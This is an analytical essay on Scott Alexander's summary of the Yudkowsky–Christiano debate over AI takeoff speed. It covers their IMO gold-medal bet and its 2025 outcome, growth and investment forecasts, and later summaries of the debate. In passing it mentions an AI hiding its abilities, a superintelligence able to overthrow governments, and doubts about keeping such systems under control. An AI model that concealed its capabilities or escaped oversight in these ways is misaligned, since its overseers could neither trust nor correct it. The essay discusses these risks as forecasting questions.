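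Someone who trusted both men equally beforehand, and who took the scoring literally, would end up here:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 67% Yudkowsky, 33% Christiano |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 48% Yudkowsky, 52% Christiano |

Christiano would need about eight wins of this kind to cancel one loss. By his own probabilities, he could expect to gain $0.92 \times 0.13 - 0.08 \times 1 \approx 0.04$ bits from the bet, and Yudkowsky, by his, could expect to gain about 0.05. At that rate, each man would need twenty to twenty-five bets before he could expect to be one bit ahead.

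One commenter objected that doubling anyone's trust in Yudkowsky was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would have shifted the ratio of trust between the two men by about 5% after a gold medal and 0.5% otherwise. According to another reply, the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while the real question was whose underlying model was right. Christiano answered that neither had particularly careful views, and he moved the passage about trust to a footnote.

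Alexander admits that he hasn't followed how the bet connects to takeoff. He blames the many comment threads, but Christiano explained the connection in the body of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would take an early gold medal as a sign that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is an update of more than one bit. Alexander's advice to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" is reasonable for a bystander but much weaker than the update Christiano described for himself.

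Christiano also noted that theorem proving, the subject of the bet, had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. A surprise there would therefore be weak evidence about his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, which was whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. He thought many other questions would bear on that, but the two hadn't found one on which their predictions differed.

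### The bets they didn't make

Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments there that he had already named several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect the training run, at least until after the world had faced the risk from misaligned AI. He would have preferred less extreme versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion.

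Christiano offered to bet on growth, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% a year, provided both men felt automation was the cause. This is easier to satisfy than his own takeoff test, since four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, less than half of a doubling.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet was harder to write. Under Christiano's terms, Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close to leave time for four such years, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the payout would come right before the end and depend on rather arbitrary conditions. A later deadline would have raised his own probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to collect.

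### July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five IMO problems and missed the sixth. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that a market on the question at the prediction site Manifold resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

Yudkowsky finished one bit ahead of Christiano, but he had also been too cautious. When the Manifold market opened in 2022, one early trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. A forecaster who adopted that 40% would have finished 1.3 bits ahead of Yudkowsky.

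The missed problem counted as the hardest one under Christiano's definition, so his 4% forecast turned out well. He gained nothing from it because Yudkowsky had never given a number to compare it with. The miss does affect how much Christiano should change his mind, since he had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as solving that problem, but somewhat less.

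Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about AI's progress, because the problems happened to be either within reach of existing AI or far beyond it. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. Google had already announced in May that its system had solved a problem rated 30, and an earlier Google system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 contest. Epoch AI does credit the new models with reliability, since they had one attempt at each problem and made no logical slips in five full proofs.

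This is close to how Christiano had feared he might lose. He wrote in 2022 that with four contests in the window, one would quite likely be easy for a machine, and that this possibility accounted for most of his 8%. But Epoch AI compared the result with the AI of spring 2025, while the bet was about what people could foresee in 2021. Christiano's rough median guess in 2021 was that in five years AI would solve 10% of the problems shortlisted for the IMO, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. Five out of six is far above that guess, even on an easy paper.

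### Investment and growth since the debate

Much of the spending that Christiano described has now happened. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five big technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, together spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and are projected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. He estimates that the US buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, about what Yudkowsky's example assigned to a single training run. Christiano also expected a rush to build computers to raise the price of inputs, and memory chips have become more expensive.

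These figures count equipment and buildings, while the two men were talking mostly about research, but they fit Christiano's forecast much better than a model that seemed to rule out trillions in investment. Christiano had said that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Spending rose steeply, but over several years.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that the US spends roughly $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, or about 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he found that the boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in the stock market brings the effect to about 0.6%. Neither figure includes productivity gains from using AI, which Furman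 thinks are just beginning to show.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, looked for that gain directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* finds that AI has had a small effect on productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has older causes. Most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all in June 2026, when the economists did most of their analysis.

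For economic output to double in four years, it must grow about 19% a year, and nothing in the US figures looks like the start of that. This doesn't yet count against Christiano or for Yudkowsky. Christiano expected the fast growth to come from more capable AI, and his offer to Yudkowsky ran until 2045. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth right up to the end, but he has no way to collect on that prediction before then.

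## The verdict, the responses and later distillations

After covering the search for bets, Alexander discusses an argument about trend lines from the readers' comments under the dialogues, and then names a winner.

### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

Matthew Barnett, a commenter who also wrote forecasting questions for Metaculus, started the argument with a graph. It showed how well successive language models had done on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The usual score is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, its perplexity is

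$$\left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 scores 4, as if it had picked each time from four equally likely words.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports Barnett as saying that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend. But in his comment on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Barnett called GPT-3 a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one, and thought ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two. Alexander leaves this out. A jump of one or two years may be small, but that isn't obvious in a debate about whether the world will get four years of warning.

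The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that a trend continues only as long as somebody keeps finding new techniques, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. GPT-3 shocked people because they had expected this trend to stop. Alexander illustrates the idea with tech industry profits, which came first from personal computers, then from smartphones and online retail, then from cryptocurrency and electric cars. He concludes that the inventors deserve credit but that Christiano's claim about gradual progress still stands. That seems right, since a total can grow steadily even if each contribution was hard to find.

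Gwern's other complaint is more serious. The scores on this benchmark, where lower is better, give no reason why a model at 0.80 should be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Alexander restates this well by imagining an AI that improves by one point a year, is useless at 80 and can take over the world at 79, and asking whether its progress was gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and called gradualism a shell game, in which abilities jump, someone points to a smooth underlying trend, and everyone is then told to expect abilities to improve smoothly.

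Alexander gets the units wrong. He asks when an AI will reach a perplexity of 0.62 and guesses around 2027, but perplexity can't fall below 1, the score for perfect prediction. Gwern's figures were in bits per character, which is the base-2 logarithm of the per-word perplexity, divided by the average number of characters in a word. With about 5.5 characters per word, 0.62 bits per character is a perplexity of about 11. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, though it will confuse anyone who looks up the benchmark.

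Christiano called Yudkowsky's complaint "totally bogus". He was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and Yudkowsky could propose something else if he didn't care about those. Alexander takes this as "a kind of argument from incredulity", meaning that Christiano can't believe that none of AI's effects would grow gradually. This understates Christiano's argument. In a paragraph that Alexander cuts, Christiano guesses that Yudkowsky can't predict money, benchmarks or anything else quantitative, and credits him with being honest about it. Christiano was asking what Yudkowsky could forecast from his view at all, which is a fair question because Yudkowsky claims that events keep confirming it.

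In his next reply, which the post also omits, Yudkowsky conceded that milestones such as GPT-3 becoming useful through prompting alone aren't good for betting, because they are much harder to pick in advance than to recognize afterwards. Barnett then challenged him to name a discontinuity and bet on it. Yudkowsky pointed to the thread on theorem proving, which led to the IMO bet. Alexander discusses the bet and the trend lines in separate parts of his post, although part of the connection he couldn't find was in the exchange he was quoting.

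Two other comments from the same discussion would have helped his readers. Edouard Harris suggested that an ability such as arithmetic may improve along a smooth curve as models grow, but that developers increase model size in large steps. A single step can then take a model halfway up the curve, which he said had happened with arithmetic in GPT-3. If so, Christiano can be right that the ability improves smoothly with size, while people who see only the released models experience the sudden jumps Yudkowsky describes.

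A commenter called RomanS described early results from BIG-bench, a set of about 200 varied text tasks. The average score grew with the logarithm of model size up to ten billion parameters, and much faster after that, roughly in proportion to size. On some tasks, performance went from almost nothing to almost human. Lukas Finnveden replied that people may have submitted tasks because small models failed at them, which would make the average start rising faster at about that size anyway. RomanS agreed that this could explain the faster growth.

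Alexander is fair to Gwern and Yudkowsky, and he is right that smooth progress on a benchmark doesn't refute them. But this part makes Christiano look more stubborn than he was.

### Naming a winner

Alexander's verdict is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He relies on two measures of opinion, a forecast on Metaculus and a survey that Rafael Harth ran among readers of the first transcript.

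| Measure | Before the debate | After | Level favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, chance that Christiano's test comes out his way | about 73% | 69% | Christiano |
| Harth's survey, median (1 = Christiano, 9 = Yudkowsky) | 5 | 7 | Yudkowsky |
| Harth's survey, mean | 5.2 | 6.06 | Yudkowsky |

Alexander says that the survey got "similar results". Both measures moved toward Yudkowsky, but only the forecast put Christiano ahead, which is what "Paul absolutely" requires. The midpoint of Harth's scale is 5, so the typical survey respondent started out neutral and ended up on Yudkowsky's side.

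The Metaculus forecast supports Christiano's position better than Alexander notices. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, which puts a slow one at about 67%, almost exactly the Metaculus figure. Yudkowsky thought it "massively overdetermined" that world output would not double over four years before it first doubled in one, so his own figure for a slow takeoff must have been close to zero. Alexander mentions Christiano's estimate in an aside near the top of the post but doesn't return to it in the verdict, where it would have helped readers.

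The survey is weak evidence. Harth had 35 responses, and the shift is more than twice as large by the median as by the mean. The respondents had also just read a lopsided document, in which Yudkowsky spent hours arguing against an essay while Christiano spent the live chat trying to find a bet. One commenter asked why anybody would have moved toward Christiano, who "made almost no arguments".

Another commenter explained why moving toward Yudkowsky's view might be a mistake. Someone who knows that a text will argue for one side should expect to find some of it persuasive, and should change their mind only if it is better or worse than expected. This commenter had found some of Yudkowsky's new arguments somewhat compelling but had expected stronger ones, and so thought they should trust his conclusion slightly less. One survey respondent hadn't changed their view at all. They had found the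 transcript "incredibly confusing" and couldn't say how the two men disagreed.

### What the forecast can show

The forecast comes from Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which opened a month after Christiano's essay and uses his wording. Alexander takes the four-point drop as a sign that the debate won some people over to Yudkowsky. The timing fits, but forecasters had other news to react to in those months. The figure has since fallen further, to 57% in April 2025, with a range from 40% to 65%, and was unchanged that October. It is still much closer to Christiano's own estimate than to Yudkowsky's.

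It is unclear what the 57% is a forecast of. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asked a simpler question on the same site, whether output will double within any four-year interval before 2050, and forecasters said 43%. That 43% should include fast takeoffs as well as slow ones, because any single year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year interval in which it at least doubles, provided people survive to measure it. A slow takeoff by 2050 can't be more likely than a takeoff of either kind by 2050, so the forecasters on Christiano's question are either predicting which doubling would come first if growth ever exploded, thinking about dates after 2050, or disagreeing with the smaller group that answered the other question.

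If everybody dies, a forecasting site also can't reward anyone who sided with Yudkowsky. A forecaster who cares about their score should answer as if humanity survives, which pushes the site's forecast toward Christiano's view.

World output may not be a good guide to how suddenly AI improves. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Their baseline for advanced economies is 4% to 5%, at which output takes about sixteen years to double. This is close to the 5% a year that Yudkowsky expected before the end, though their reasons are economic and they don't predict an end. If they are right, the four-year doubling might not appear for decades, even if AI's abilities grew smoothly.

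Other forecasters expect events to move too fast for the test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could have the best humans in the world instead. If output exploded soon after, following three years of 3% growth, Christiano would be right by his own definition only within a narrow range: the world economy would have to grow by at least 83% in the fourth year, to complete a four-year doubling, but by less than 100%, to avoid doubling in that year alone.

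Christiano no longer sounds as though he expects the plentiful warning that his side of the debate stands for. In *Paul Christiano*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from November 2026, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thought no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

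The end of Alexander's post prepares readers for this better than the verdict does. He closes with a comment by Raemon, who says that some people use Christiano's view as an excuse to believe in a rosier world. Raemon thinks the gradual world may be more frightening, because plans go out of date as the situation keeps changing and "dumb, boring" AI systems might kill everyone before any self-improving one appears. Alexander made a similar point a year later with his comparison to Everest. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on who won the debate, is to prepare for both kinds of takeoff and to argue about their odds only where the preparations conflict.

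### A distillation modeled on Alexander's

Callum McDougall learned of the dialogues from Alexander's post. He found it extremely clear and wanted to distill another conversation in the series the same way, which he did in 2022 for a competition at UC Berkeley. In that conversation, Yudkowsky, Christiano and several other researchers discuss what past inventions, startups and differences between people suggest about sudden progress.

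McDougall gives each of these subjects its own part and admits that the division is a little artificial. Alexander refers readers to Katja Grace only for examples of smooth progress, but McDougall reports that she and her colleagues at AI Impacts also looked for jumps. Across 38 technological trends, they found ten events that were clearly worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. They had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this isn't a base rate. One commenter estimated a base rate of 24%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, partly because the atomic bomb relied on entirely new physics and he saw nothing comparable ahead for AI.

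McDougall's examples also show why jumps happen, which matters more for AI than how often they do. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells more than 40 kilometers into the air, six times the previous record for any man-made object, but had little military value. Large jumps are easier on measures that few people need to improve, which helps Christiano's case. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919 (McDougall has 1909), was a jump because airplanes had been improving for years before one had enough range to cross, and that one was already much faster than any ship. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, Yudkowsky's case looks better.

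Alexander doesn't pick a winner. He ends with Nate Soares's observation that neither side could use the other's way of thinking without making predictions that seemed obviously bad. This shows readers where the conversation got stuck, which a count of supporters can't do. For example, Yudkowsky's side couldn't apply gradualism to Steve Jobs, who reportedly searched for a successor as good as himself and failed, and Christiano's side couldn't apply the idea of hidden secrets to startups that make physical products.

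McDougall also inherited some of Alexander's simplifications. He introduces the debate with Alexander's example of a company that forgot to have a sales department, and he repeats the split between contingent and fundamental disagreements, though Yudkowsky never divided his case that way. McDougall's version of the split also replaces the AI that hides its abilities with the industry's ability to pick up gains quickly. Readers who learn about the debate from McDougall will probably think this split is how Yudkowsky and Christiano themselves described their differences.

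### Does a 10% gain explode?

A short exchange under McDougall's entry shows what readers could still get wrong after two careful summaries. A commenter tried to explain that AI could help with AI research without causing an explosion. If AI makes research 10% better, the commenter wrote, an intelligence of 10 rises to 11, then about 11.1, then about 11.11, and never gets much further. If AI makes research 100% better, it rises to 20, 40, 80 and so on forever.

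Another reader answered that a 10% gain should give 11, then 12.1, then 13.31, which also grows forever. The commenter replied, "Yep, I'm wrong." But the two were applying the 10% to different things.

| Round | Each round adds 10% of the current level | Each gain is 10% of the previous gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 13.31 | 11.11 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 11.11 |

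The commenter's first sequence is a valid example of self-improvement that fizzles out, but it doesn't follow from the words "10% better", and the commenter switched to the other rule for the 100% case. The outcome depends on whether each gain is larger or smaller than the one before it, which is the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. Alexander said the comparison confused him and moved on, and McDougall left it out, so neither gave the commenter a way to see this.

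Growth that never stops isn't necessarily sudden, either. Growth of 10% a round means doubling about every seven years if a round takes a year, or about every week if a round takes a day.

### Other ways to summarize the debate

MIRI's index covers the same transcript in three bullet points. The first gives the section numbers for Yudkowsky's commentary and the live debate, so readers can go straight to either one in the original. Alexander quotes at length without indicating where in the transcript the passages appear.

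The other two bullets give each man's position, but they describe the disagreement differently and leave out the doubling test. In MIRI's version, Christiano thinks that systems like GPT-3 are already essentially the right technology and only need steady scaling over the coming decades, while Yudkowsky thinks that nobody yet knows how to build general AI. This usefully explains why the two men read GPT-3 so differently, though it makes Christiano sound more certain than he was. MIRI also employs Yudkowsky, so it isn't a neutral source.

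Issawiki, a personal wiki, has a page of notes on the MIRI conversations with separate columns for summaries and the writer's own thoughts. Readers can always tell the two apart, whereas Alexander moves between reporting and judging within a paragraph. The writer took detailed, rather annoyed notes on Yudkowsky's talk with Ngo and identified two questions as the main cruxes, but left the row for Yudkowsky and Christiano blank.

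McDougall's entry and the AI Safety Fundamentals recording are documented uses of Alexander's post. The evidence that the post caused the wider interest in distillation is weaker. Wentworth published his call for distillers in the same week, so neither post probably prompted the other, and the Berkeley competition shows only that other people also wanted more distillation.

Writers on AI still argue about takeoff speed, but they didn't necessarily get the subject from Alexander. Cotra, for example, had talked with both Yudkowsky and Christiano in the 2021 dialogues and hardly needed his summary. Her *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) argues that takeoff speed explains much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. She suspects that many unworried people now expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. By contrast,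 Christiano, the leading defender of a slow takeoff in 2022, was a safety researcher who expected the world to go crazy before the end. A reader who applies Alexander's definitions to Cotra's essay could easily mistake her unworried people for Christiano's allies.

Cotra also proposes a different measure. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Moll and Imas expect the lag between a discovery and its effect on GDP to hold growth down, and her measure avoids that lag. It would also give a result sooner than Christiano's doublings, though not before AI can do all of that work.
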